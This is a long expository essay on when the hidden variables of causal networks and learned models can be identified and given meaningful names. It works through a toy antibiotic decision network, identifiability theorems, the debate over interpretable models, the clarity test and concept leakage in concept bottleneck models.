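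The wrong label can make a correct challenge fail. Suppose a doctor shows that an outbreak has raised the infection rate to 60%, which would reverse a refusal in the infection network. In the copy network, the doctor would replace 0.31 with 0.6, but a negative test would still mean that Z17 is certainly 0, so the scores would stay at 70.9 and 76.5 and the patient would wrongly go without the drug. If the variable had still been called Z17, the doctor would at least have realised that there was no obvious number to change.

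### What more measurements can settle

A second quick test, with errors independent of the first, would show that the copy network is wrong. Among untreated patients whose first test was negative, the infection network predicts that 79% recover if the second test is also negative and 63% if it is positive. The copy network predicts 76.5% in both cases, because the first test has already determined Z17.

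Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove a general result of this kind. Suppose a hidden variable has r states, and the yes/no measurements are independent of each other once its state is known. Then the following number of measurements, p, is enough to identify the model, apart from exceptional cases and the naming of the states:

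p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. Two states need three measurements, which the two quick tests and recovery would provide. An exceptional case would be a test that is equally likely to be positive in both states.

Counting a model's parameters does not always show whether the data can determine them. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three hidden states and four yes/no measurements. It has 14 parameters, and the data provide 15 numbers, yet infinitely many parameter settings fit the data equally well.

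Medical researchers run into this problem when no test is perfect. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* treats infection as a hidden yes/no variable for each of 93 samples from foot wounds. With only two tests, PCR (which detects the bacteria's DNA) and culture, the model had many equally good solutions, and the estimates depended on where the computer started its search. Adding a third test, the Gram stain, gave usable estimates, including that culture detected 91% of infections.

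Those estimates still assume that the tests err independently. A model with two hidden states and three yes/no tests has seven parameters, and the data provide exactly seven numbers, so none are left to check this assumption. It may be false, since a sample that misses the infected part of a wound could cause errors in all three tests.

No number of tests can determine which hidden state is which, a problem statisticians call label switching. If we swap the states of B, 70% of patients are in state 1, the test is positive for 10% of them, and the drug does nothing for them. This version fits the data as well as the original, but someone who assumed that 1 meant "infected" would conclude that the drug was useless against infection. The states of a five-state variable can be labelled in 120 ways, all of which fit equally well.

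Mislabelling a hidden class is usually easy to correct, but only because people know what the tests are for. *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis*, a study of a disease caused by parasitic worms, states the assumption that its two hidden classes are people with and without the disease. If all the tests also reacted to a harmless relative of the parasite, the class labelled as diseased would include people who carried only that relative, and the test results alone might not reveal the mistake.

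### Hidden variables that can take any value

Programs that learn from images or sensor readings usually have many hidden variables, each of which can take any value. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classic attempt to recover such variables. It assumes that independent sources s produced the measurements x through some function, x = f(s), and is used to estimate s from x. If each measurement is a weighted sum of the sources, and the sources don't follow bell curves, the data determine everything about the sources except their order and scale.

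If f can be any smooth, invertible function, the method fails. The mathematician Georges Darmois found the reason in 1952. Suppose a hospital measures each patient's heart rate and temperature. It could replace the temperature with a percentile, the share of patients with the same heart rate who have a lower temperature:

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Here X₁ is heart rate and X₂ is temperature. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every heart rate, so they are independent of heart rate. Heart rate and the percentile together also contain all the original information, so they count as two independent sources. But the hospital could have started with temperature, or with any smooth mixture of the two measurements, and found a different pair.

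*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, because any measured variable could count as one of the hidden sources. The copy network has the same problem. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that infinitely many solutions always exist unless something restricts f.

Machine learning researchers nevertheless hoped that neural networks would find meaningful variables without help. They wanted "disentangled" representations, in which changing one real factor, such as the size of an object in a picture, changes only one learned variable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose the real factors z are independent, there are at least two of them, and they have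 a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z
- every component of f(z) depends on every component of z

A model built on f(z) can therefore produce the same data as a model built on z, even though its variables mix all the real factors. For example, suppose a patient's recovery depends on the severity of the infection and the patient's frailty, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. A program could instead learn their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A doctor could find evidence about frailty but would be unlikely to guess that a learned variable was severity minus frailty.

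Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without knowing the real factors. They note that their theorem covers arbitrary models, and that real data may have structure a method can exploit. The experiments tested only variations of one type of neural network, so they are weaker evidence about newer methods.

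### What interventions can recover

An outbreak could show that the copy network is wrong. That network predicts that 76.5% of untreated patients with a negative test recover, however common positive tests become. In an outbreak with a 60% infection rate, only 70% would recover. Records from two wards that differ only in their infection rates would provide ten numbers, enough to identify the infection network's eight parameters apart from label swapping.

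Causal representation learning develops this idea by trying to learn hidden variables and the causal graph connecting them, usually by comparing data from before and after interventions. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain how this can work when all relationships are linear. An intervention on a hidden variable with no parents changes that variable's distribution but none of the mechanisms downstream. This leaves a simple mathematical pattern in the correlations between the measurements. A program can look for this pattern, set the variable aside and repeat for the next one.

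How much the program can recover depends on the interventions. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its parents, as do(a) does, while a soft one only changes how the variable responds to them. Moran and Aragam and *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) summarise results like these:

| Interventions | Measurements | What can be recovered |
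|---|---|---|
| One perfect intervention on each hidden variable | Weighted sums of the hidden variables | The variables, up to order and scale, and the whole graph |
| Perfect interventions that each affect several unknown variables | Weighted sums | The same |
| Soft interventions that each affect several unknown variables | Weighted sums | Only which variables are upstream of which |
| Two perfect interventions on each hidden variable | More general functions | The variables, up to order and a separate rescaling of each, and then the graph |

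Even when the relationships are linear, recovering the graph requires at least one intervention on every hidden variable. Biologists can do this with genes by switching them off one at a time, but doctors cannot infect patients as an experiment.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines the best case as follows:

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j)) for every j

Here Z* contains the real variables and Z the learned ones, π reorders them, and each ψⱼ is a one-to-one change of scale. If severity were the fourth real variable, the program might return it as Z17 on a reversed scale. In a weaker case, the program recovers only blocks of variables. It might return two numbers that together determine severity and frailty, though neither number corresponds to severity or frailty alone.

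*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) cites a proof that, for linear measurements, no method can recover the order and scale of the hidden variables without further assumptions about them. Knowing more about the interventions may not help either. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) shows that knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets up to a reordering. A hospital could know that two vaccines act on the same hidden variable without knowing whether that variable was Z4 or Z17.

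### Why a recovered variable still has no name

Suppose a program has recovered Z17 perfectly, apart from its order and scale. Moran and Aragam argue that this partly answers whether anyone can interpret the variable, but not whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, produces well-defined variables that often have no clear interpretation. Researchers therefore usually need outside information, such as human labels or a description of what each intervention did.

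Moran and Aragam describe a genetics project in which a program learned which hidden variable each gene affected when activated. Biologists could then interpret a hidden variable by looking at which genes affected it, because they knew which gene they had activated in each experiment.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) is more optimistic, describing the recovery of individual variables as a stronger foundation for interpretability and a guarantee that makes meaningful interpretation and control possible. This is compatible with Moran and Aragam's view. Recovery rules out cases like the copy network, in which the data don't single out any one variable to name, but it doesn't provide the name. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is more sceptical. It treats the "true" variables in these theorems as reference points for stating which distinctions can be drawn from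 the data, and says that identifiability does not yield "a unique ontology of concepts".

A variable can also have a meaning without being identified. The hospital's records do not identify B, since the copy network fits them equally well. B means infection because the network's builders defined it that way, and they can take its numbers from other sources, such as laboratory studies comparing the quick test with cultures. A doctor can challenge those numbers with the same kind of study.

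The most direct attempt to close the gap is CausalBridge, a program from October 2026. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, start from the fact that causal discovery returns a hidden variable with a place in the graph but no name. They argue that a name would turn it into a hypothesis that people can test. Their program works in three steps:

1. It learns a causal graph from the measurements, adding hidden variables where needed.
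2. It represents the meanings of the few known names as lists of numbers, and finds similar lists for the unnamed variables that fit the graph.
3. A language model turns each list into a name.

The researchers tested CausalBridge on questionnaires, robots and a car by hiding between 20% and 90% of the variables' names. On one drive, it correctly named a signal as the car's longitudinal acceleration (how quickly it sped up or slowed down along the road). A rival method called that signal pitch rate and gave another signal the same name. With half the names hidden, CausalBridge did 2.2 times as well as the best rival on the car's signals. For the latent variables behind questionnaire answers, its lead grew from 1.5 times with 20% of the names hidden to 1.9 times with 75% hidden.

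These results show that a variable's causes and effects contain useful clues to its meaning. But the method needs some correct names to start from, and its lead on the robots and the car narrowed when 90% of the names were missing. The graph also fits several meanings, and the program chooses among them partly by preferring ones close to common English phrases. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on systems whose variables' real names they already knew, so they could check every answer.

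The program could not help with the two antibiotic networks because they have the same graph and produce the same records. Any method that relies only on the graph and the records must give their hidden nodes the same name. The name "infection" would be right for B but wrong for Z17.

### Can a patient do without inside knowledge?

A patient may be able to contest a decision without knowing what the latent variable Z17 means. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Huang and Grote don't require this information to be about the model's internal logic, partly because some errors lie outside the model.

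Two of their cases support this view. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figures for her debts and income, so knowing how the model works would add nothing. Kyle Behm, a real job applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. His complaint needs evidence that he would have got an interview with a better test score, and that his illness lowered his score but doesn't affect his work. He can make this case without knowing how the software combined his answers.

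Huang and Grote also distinguish between evidence that is strong enough to start a review and evidence that is strong enough to overturn the decision. Their definition requires only the first. This makes their claim more plausible, because a patient with a surprising culture result clearly deserves a review whatever Z17 means. Whether the review can correct the network is another matter. The table compares what happens to several challenges if the hidden node is B and if it is an unexplained Z17:

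| Challenge | If the node is B | If the node is Z17 |
|---|---|---|
| The sample was spoiled | Remove the test result | The same |
| The drug's penalty is too high | Change the 10 | The same |
| A culture shows infection | Set B to 1 | A doctor can overrule the system, but has nowhere to enter the result |
| The infection rate has risen | Change the 0.3 | Nobody knows which number to change |
| The drug works less well against this strain | Change the 0.9 | Nobody knows which number to change |
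| The patient has a symptom that the network ignores | Add the symptom as an effect of B | Nobody knows whether to connect it to Z17 |

The objection is therefore right about wrong inputs, and about patients who can prove the result was wrong in their own case. These may well be the most common challenges, and they matter most to the person making them. But overruling the system does not correct the network. The hospital could collect new records and retrain the whole network, but this would take time, and the doctor still couldn't point to the number that was wrong.

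Another of Huang and Grote's cases shows how a challenge can depend on a hidden variable's meaning. A model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he argues that the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. (The example is imperfect, since thalassaemia can itself cause fatigue.)

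Suppose the model were a network in which diet affected Z17 and Z17 affected fatigue. If Z17 were iron, a blood test would show that the network had the wrong value for Yaojun. If Z17 were vitamin B12, which vegan diets also tend to lack, his iron level would be irrelevant. Without knowing what Z17 stood for, he could ask for a review but could not show that the prediction was wrong.

Discrimination can be harder still to prove. Suppose the software that rejected Behm used many small details of his answers to estimate a hidden variable that closely tracked bipolar disorder. The disorder would not be an input, so he could not ask what the software would have decided without it. He could change his answers one at a time, but each change might make little difference. His most useful evidence would be what the hidden variable stood for.

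## Whether a node's name carries any information

Names play no part in the network's calculations. If the hospital renamed its infection node Z17, the network would still recommend the drug for the same patients. Some critics conclude that a causal network with readable names is no easier to interpret than a neural network, whose parts have no names.

### McDermott's renaming test

The complaint is older than Bayesian networks. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) accused AI researchers of fooling themselves with "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine (2009) explains that these are names for what someone would like a program to do, not for what it does.

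The best-known example is McDermott's, quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. If a researcher calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, McDermott advises calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. He also describes a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Replacing STATE-OF-MIND with an arbitrary symbol gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked "much more dubious". Yudkowsky, in *Truly Part of You*, replaces all the names. He writes that deleted names "don't grow back", and that nobody could tell whether G1071(G1072, G1073) was about happiness or hamburgers.

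A program can pass McDermott's test, since he says that the researcher is begging the question "until proven innocent". Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of benchmarks. When programs beat the human score on datasets named after skills such as reading comprehension, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading, although the datasets tested only a narrow version of the skill.

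### The same numbers on a farm

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, applied the renaming test to causal networks. In his example, a network of the kind Pearl uses, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth argues that this network looks easy to interpret mostly because of its labels. The same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect his sleep, and how sleep affects his productivity the next day.

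The antibiotic network can likewise move to a farm without a single number changing:

| Node | At the hospital | On the farm |
|---|---|---|
| B | The patient has the infection | The field has a fungus |
| T | The quick test is positive | A leaf test is positive |
| A | The patient gets the antibiotic | The farmer sprays the field |
| R | The patient recovers | The crop survives |
| U | 100 for recovery, minus 10 for the drug | 100 for the crop, minus 10 for the spray |

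After a negative leaf test, not spraying scores 76.5 points and spraying scores 70.9, so the farmer should not spray. Nothing in the tables indicates whether they describe patients or wheat.

For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Researchers who find a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees have interpreted that neuron. Interpreting a causal network likewise means working out what each node stands for without its label, and he says we are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. He even suggests that labels do harm, because people who read "sprinkler" on a node think they know what it means, a mistake nobody makes with an unlabelled neuron.

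He is right that naming a node doesn't show that the name is correct. Calling the copy network's hidden node "infection" changed none of its predictions and made its errors harder to notice. But names still have content. By calling B "infection", the hospital commits itself to claims that a laboratory can check, such as that 30% of patients have the bacterium and that the quick test detects it in 80% of those patients. The farmer's labels lead to different claims, which someone would have to check in a field. If the nodes had only arbitrary symbols, neither the hospital nor the farmer would have claimed anything about patients or crops that could be wrong.

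### Names from data and names from builders

One reader of Wentworth's post replied that a model's variables have labels because the data have labels, and that removing them turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one. This is a good reply for three of the antibiotic network's nodes. A nurse enters the test result at T and carries out the decision at A, and somebody later records whether the patient recovered. The network's arithmetic doesn't use the labels, but if those on the nurse's screen were wrong, the nurse would enter the wrong facts and the system would make different decisions.

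The reply doesn't help with B, because the hospital's records have no column for infection.

Another reader argued that a network's builders give its symbols their meaning, since whoever added B to the graph decided that it stood for infection. Wentworth answered that even in large programs written by people, variables often stop matching what their names describe, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He accepted that, for systems of the same size, the problem is much worse when a program generates the variables. A critic replied that this concession contradicts the title of his post.

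A builder's definition of a node may also stop applying when the network's probabilities change. Suppose the hospital builds the infection network by hand, then has a program re-estimate its seven probabilities from new records every month. The records are not enough to determine all seven, so the probabilities could drift to those of the copy network while the node is still called "infection". The hospital could prevent this by fixing the test's two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1, at values from laboratory studies, which would leave only as many unknowns as the records can determine.

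### Putting the names back

Some networks contain enough information to show where deleted names belong, so Yudkowsky's remark that deleted names don't grow back is too pessimistic for them. If someone removes the five names from the antibiotic network but keeps a list of them, only one of the 120 ways to put them back makes medical sense. The shapes of the nodes show which are the decision and the score, and the arrows determine where the other three names go, because a test result doesn't cause an infection.

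Two ways of assigning names fit the sprinkler network's graph, since swapping "rain" and "sprinkler" leaves it unchanged. The probability tables could distinguish them if it rains more in spring and people use the sprinkler more in summer.

A graph can therefore help to match names to nodes, but it cannot supply the list of names. Without the slips of paper, the farm's names would fit the graph as well as the hospital's.

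Someone who could also watch the network being used would not need a list. They would see that T becomes 1 when a line appears on a test strip, and that a nurse gives a patient the drug when A is 1. For the hidden node, they could compare the network's probabilities with laboratory cultures. The infection network implies that 8.7% of patients with a negative quick test are infected. If the copy network's Z17 stood for infection, none of those patients would be infected. A few hundred perfectly accurate cultures would show which figure was right.

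On Wallace's (2024) account of representation, it is reasonable to check B against a microbiologist's model of infection, even though a sceptic might object that "culture" is only another name we take on trust. *Learning to Represent* answers a similar objection about physics, the common claim that a mathematical theory can represent something only if someone has already described it in words. Wallace holds that representation is a mathematical relation between a theory's models and the system as some other model represents it. He accepts that this is circular, but argues that the circle is harmless because we have no access to the world except through some representation. If we required evidence that depended on no other model, we would have to reject microbiology too.

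People may need little evidence to work out what a node means. According to *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, children need only a handful of examples, and sometimes just one, to learn roughly what a new word means. If each example ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, five examples could pick out one meaning from only 32. Children must therefore begin with a short list of things that a word might mean. A doctor's list for a hidden node in a medical network would include "infection" but probably not "severity minus frailty", the learned variable from the previous section.

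Researchers can gather the same kind of evidence about neurons by checking whether a neuron responds when a tree is present. Wentworth is right that the task is similar in both cases. Its difficulty depends on whether anyone has a candidate meaning to test and how many nodes need one.

### What a reader can learn without names

Others reply that people can learn things from a network before they know what its nodes mean. A reader of the renamed antibiotic network could still see that one action subtracts 10 points, that it is worth taking when the hidden node has a probability above 0.2, and that the test affects the outcome only through the decision. They would also know which number the system maximises. In a neural network, researchers might have to search for all of this.

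One reader argued that it would be great progress to discover that a neural network worked by performing Bayesian inference on some enormous causal network, even if researchers couldn't interpret the causal network's nodes. The reader added that people who use causal networks directly start with that progress already made. Wentworth partly agreed, but replied that the advantage comes from the inference procedure. Without it, he said, a causal network has basically the same structure as a neural network, since both are circuits.

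A doctor might see from the network's structure that the system is designed to make R equal 1, which earns 100 points, without knowing whether R stands for a patient's recovery or an empty bed. The doctor needs to know what R means to judge whether the system should have that goal.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "interpretable". Another reader described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. The reader considered it interpretable because anyone could predict that it would fail in autumn. Wentworth considered it uninterpretable, at least as a tree detector, because it doesn't reliably track trees. Calling it a green-pixel detector, as McDermott would have recommended, would remove most of this disagreement.

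### Five nodes or a trillion

Steven Byrnes reviewed Wentworth's post and agreed with its main point, but thought the title was too strong. He compared the number of unlabelled parameters that deep learning and a probabilistic model would need for the same task. If deep learning needs 5,000 and the probabilistic model needs five, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a quadrillion and a trillion, the probabilistic model might still be easier in some sense, but nobody could understand either. Byrnes suggested a title along the lines of "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

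Another commenter doubted that the reduction in parameters would usually be large. They thought a probabilistic model needs far fewer parameters only when people already understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are too noisy to support a more complicated model. The antibiotic network is small for the first reason.

A contributor to *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion among users of the statistical language Stan, says that Bayesian models can be "utterly opaque" unless their authors write them to be understood. The contributor adds that authors can do this and that others generally expect them to.

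Large simulators are the best counterexamples to the claim that useful models must be unreadable. One commenter listed the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan (which models how light forms images), and GLEAMviz (which simulates global epidemics). Perhaps no one person understands all of such a program, but people can look up what each part is for. Byrnes agreed that readable models can be useful but doubted that they could be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

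People wrote those simulators, and each covers a limited subject. The best-known attempt to write down general knowledge by hand is Cyc, a database of common sense. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms. That is roughly 10,000 axioms per person per year. If describing a node took as long as writing an axiom, a billion nodes would take 100,000 person-years. By 2021, after 35 years, Cyc (2021) put the total at tens of millions of rules.

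Wentworth therefore thinks the fair comparison is between two learned models. A causal network could in principle do whatever a neural network does, but not if someone had to write it all by hand. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by asking readers to imagine another type of model that predicts human text as well as the large language model GPT-4. People write about almost everything, so the model would have to represent almost everything, and it would be hard to understand no matter what its parts looked like.

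Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, argues that a short learning algorithm may be easy to read at first, but what it learns will not be short. Wyeth cites a proof by Shane Legg that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

Legg's result limits how short such a predictor can be, but its parts could still have meanings, just as people can read any page of a long encyclopedia. A stronger objection is that nobody could read enough descriptions of the parts. At one minute each, reading a billion accurate descriptions would take about 1,900 years.

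How much this matters depends on what the reader is trying to do. Someone who has to vouch for the whole system would need most of the descriptions, while a patient contesting one decision needs only those for the nodes that affected it. The patient could manage ten such nodes, but if there were thousands, each with a tiny effect, accurate names would not help much.

A commenter on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* estimates that making a neural network sparse enough to be useful for interpretation, by removing most of its connections, makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The commenter adds that weaker pressure toward sparsity leaves the network almost as messy as before.

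Some researchers hope to build readable models without writing them entirely by hand. *Symbolic PFNs (SPFNs)* proposes training language models to turn data into Bayesian models written in Stan, which people could read and run. ProbComp (2026), a project on probabilistic programming, describes systems whose code is partly written by engineers, partly learned from data and partly generated from natural language. Naming variables could then take much less work than it did for Cyc. But a language model can mislabel a variable "infection" just as a programmer can, and the hospital would still need cultures to check the name.

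## What a node's label must satisfy

We can use lab cultures to check whether a node is correctly labeled "infection" only if the label is specific enough for a culture result to confirm or refute. Even a specific label can be wrong about its node, and a correct label can become wrong once the system starts making decisions.

### The clairvoyant's questions

Decision analysts use the clarity test to check whether a label is definite. According to Ronald Howard's 1988 paper *Decision Analysis*, the test makes sure "we know what we are talking about". McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, call it the clairvoyance test. They imagine a clairvoyant who can answer any question correctly, even about the future, but has no expertise and cannot analyse. A variable passes if the clairvoyant could give its value at once, without asking what the question means.

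The label "a company's production costs in 2010" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether the costs are in today's dollars and whether they include depreciation and fixed costs. McNamee and Celona warn that the test is "surprisingly difficult to pass".

"Infection" fails too. The clairvoyant would ask which bacterium we mean, at what time, and whether someone who carries it without being ill counts. The last question alone can change a decision. Suppose 30% of patients are ill from the bacterium and another 25% carry it harmlessly in the throat. The network's builders meant the illness, so they entered 0.3. Later, a laboratory finds the bacterium in throat swabs from 55% of patients and reports that as the infection rate. If someone replaces the 0.3 with 0.55, the probability of infection after a negative test rises from 8.7% to 21%, and the system gives the drug.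 Both figures are correct, but the laboratory counted harmless carriers as infected and the builders did not. The label "The bacterium is in the patient's blood when the nurse takes the sample", with the bacterium named, would have prevented the mistake.

A node called "severity" is worse, because the label doesn't specify what is severe, on what scale or when. If a doctor objected that the network had underestimated a patient's severity, nobody could show whether the doctor was right. The label "the patient will need oxygen within 48 hours of admission" would pass the test, although it leaves out some of what doctors mean by severity.

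The values of a node need clear labels as well. McNamee and Celona require the possible outcomes to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that exactly one occurs. An infection node with the values "bacterial" and "viral" fails this requirement because a patient can have both kinds of infection or neither.

A variable can pass the clarity test even if only the clairvoyant could observe it. But passing the test doesn't show that the label fits the node. For example, "infection" is the wrong label for the copy network's hidden node, no matter how precisely we define infection.

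### Turning the knobs

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines whether a label fits in terms of the person who has to understand it. A model's variable is aligned with one of that person's concepts if the concept's name can be transferred to the variable without changing the name's meaning.

They compare this to giving someone a set of knobs, each of which controls one of the person's own concepts, and a display of the model's variables. Turning the knob for infection means intervening to make a patient infected or uninfected. If a variable on the display responds to this knob and no other, and the person can follow how it responds, they can call it "infection". (Each knob has to change only one thing, which real interventions often fail to do.)

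In symbols, an aligned variable has the form:

Mⱼ = μⱼ(H_π(j), Nⱼ)

Here Mⱼ is the model's variable, H_π(j) is the human concept that matches it, μⱼ describes how the variable depends on the concept, and Nⱼ is random noise. There are two conditions:

- **D1:** While H_π(j) stays fixed, Mⱼ does not respond to changes in any other concept.
- **D2:** Averaged over the noise, Mⱼ always rises or always falls as H_π(j) rises.

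The learned variable "severity minus frailty" fails D1 because two knobs move it. The copy network's Z17 also fails if its label is "infection". Painting a positive line on a test strip switches Z17 from 0 to 1 without infecting anybody, so Z17 is aligned with the test result instead. The painted line would also wrongly raise the infection network's probability that B is 1, but B itself would still be 0, and a culture could show this.

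A variable that measures how far a patient's temperature is from 37°C satisfies D1, because only the temperature knob changes it, but it fails D2. A value of 2 could mean a fever of 39°C or a dangerously low 35°C, and a doctor who thought the variable was simply "temperature" could not tell which.

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, in which each learned variable depends on at most one real factor. Disentanglement doesn't guarantee D2 because it doesn't limit the form of this dependence. For example, a program could represent a low bacterial count as 2, a medium one as 3 and a high one as 1. The variable would contain everything about the count and nothing else, but a doctor who saw it fall from 3 to 1 might think the patient was getting better.

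A yes/no variable satisfies D2 easily, since its probability of being 1 only has to rise or fall when the concept is present. D2 allows either direction, so it doesn't rule out label switching. Someone turning the knob would notice that the states of B were swapped, but a doctor who sees only the label would not. The label therefore has to specify which value means "infected".

Alignment also makes names much easier to find. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching yes/no concepts to unaligned variables could take up to 2ⁿ labelled examples for n concepts, or 1,024 for ten. If the variables are aligned, varying each one once is enough.

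### Concepts that influence one another

The knobs are harder to use when one concept affects another, as is normal in medicine. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a piece of metal that changes colour as it heats up. Turning the temperature knob also turns the colour knob, so two variables on the display change. A person who knows about hot metal expects this, and would not call a variable "temperature" if it did not affect the colour variable. To tell the two variables apart, the person can hold the metal's colour fixed and check that only the temperature variable still responds to heat.

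The definition also allows groups of variables to match groups of concepts. A program might store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of how far across and how far up it is. The two pairs contain the same information, although no single variable matches a single concept. D1 then applies to whole groups, and D2 requires the translation between the groups to be reversible and simple enough for a person to follow.

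No formula determines what a person can follow, and Marconato and colleagues suggest finding out through user studies. This makes the definition much less strict. Severity and frailty are easy to calculate from their sum and difference, so the sum and difference might well satisfy the definition. A doctor would still have to do that arithmetic before challenging either number.

Even if every node is aligned, the model's arrows can be wrong. For example, a model might have aligned variables for a metal's temperature and colour but no arrow between them. Raising the temperature in the model would then leave the colour unchanged, whereas real metal would start to glow. Marconato and colleagues therefore add a condition, called causal abstraction, for models that have their own causal graph. Intervening on a concept and then translating the result into the model's variables must give the same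 result as translating the intervention first and then applying it in the model.

The antibiotic network would fail this condition if it lacked the arrow from B to R. Its table for recovery would contain only the averages, 83% with the drug and 68% without it. The system would then give the drug to everyone, including patients with a negative test, even though every node had the right name.

### Information the label doesn't mention

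Concept leakage occurs when a labelled variable carries information about something its label does not mention. Researchers have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, where a neural network estimates named concepts from an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and a second part uses those concepts to predict, for example, the species. The antibiotic system would work similarly if a neural network read an X-ray and supplied a score for infection.

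Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, trained such a model on pictures of white shapes near the centre of the frame, with correct labels for each one's shape, size and rotation. They then moved the shapes around and tested whether a simple classifier could use the model's variables to tell which ones were close to a particular corner. The labels didn't cover position, so the classifier should have done no better than guessing. It scored 80%, where guessing scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%. In a second experiment, variables trained to recognise only handwritten 4s and 5s helped to tell whether other digits were odd or even, with a score of 28%.

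Checking the variables against correct labels would not necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose the neural network in the hospital gives these infection scores, and half of the patients are frail:

| | Frail | Not frail |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Uninfected | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "infected", the network classifies every patient correctly. But the exact score also reveals who is frail, and any part of the system that uses the score can learn to exploit this.

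Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this extra information with a concepts-task leakage score:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ is the model's version of it and y is the outcome to predict. H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much of that uncertainty knowing the concept removes. Suppose that, without the drug, 20% of frail infected patients and 60% of other infected patients recover, while 70% of frail uninfected patients and 90% of other uninfected patients do. These rates average to the network's usual 0.4 for infected patients and 0.8 for uninfected ones. Knowing who is infected removes 12% of the uncertainty about recovery, but knowing the score removes 20%, so the leakage is about 0.08. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much the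 model's concepts reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do.

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that were almost equally accurate but leaked different amounts of extra information through their concept scores. In one pair, both models got every concept and every outcome right. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model still got every outcome right, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33% because it had been relying on the leaked information.

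This matters for contesting decisions because people often challenge a decision by correcting a value, such as setting infection to 1 after a positive culture. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that uses a biopsy to recommend cancer treatments. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts, so the model's score for tumour grade may also encode this information. If a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

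Across eight datasets, the concepts-task leakage score correlated with the accuracy that models lost after such corrections, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. The correlation was weakest for images of skin lesions, the only medical dataset, so a low score would not be enough to assure a hospital that a model would stay accurate after corrections.

### Where leakage comes from

Models leak more when the named concepts are not enough for the task. Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts and found more leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they trained.

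*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, a dataset with 158 object classes but only 40 concepts, such as the parts an object has. A model given only the true concepts gets the class right about 12% of the time. A standard concept bottleneck model got 71% right, and 99% of its concept predictions were correct. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best possible with the true concepts. Here, leakage is about 59 percentage points.

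Alshami and colleagues also checked which parts of each picture the models used to recognise a concept. On this dataset, only about 11% to 23% of the evidence came from the region that the concept described, depending on the model and the tracing method.

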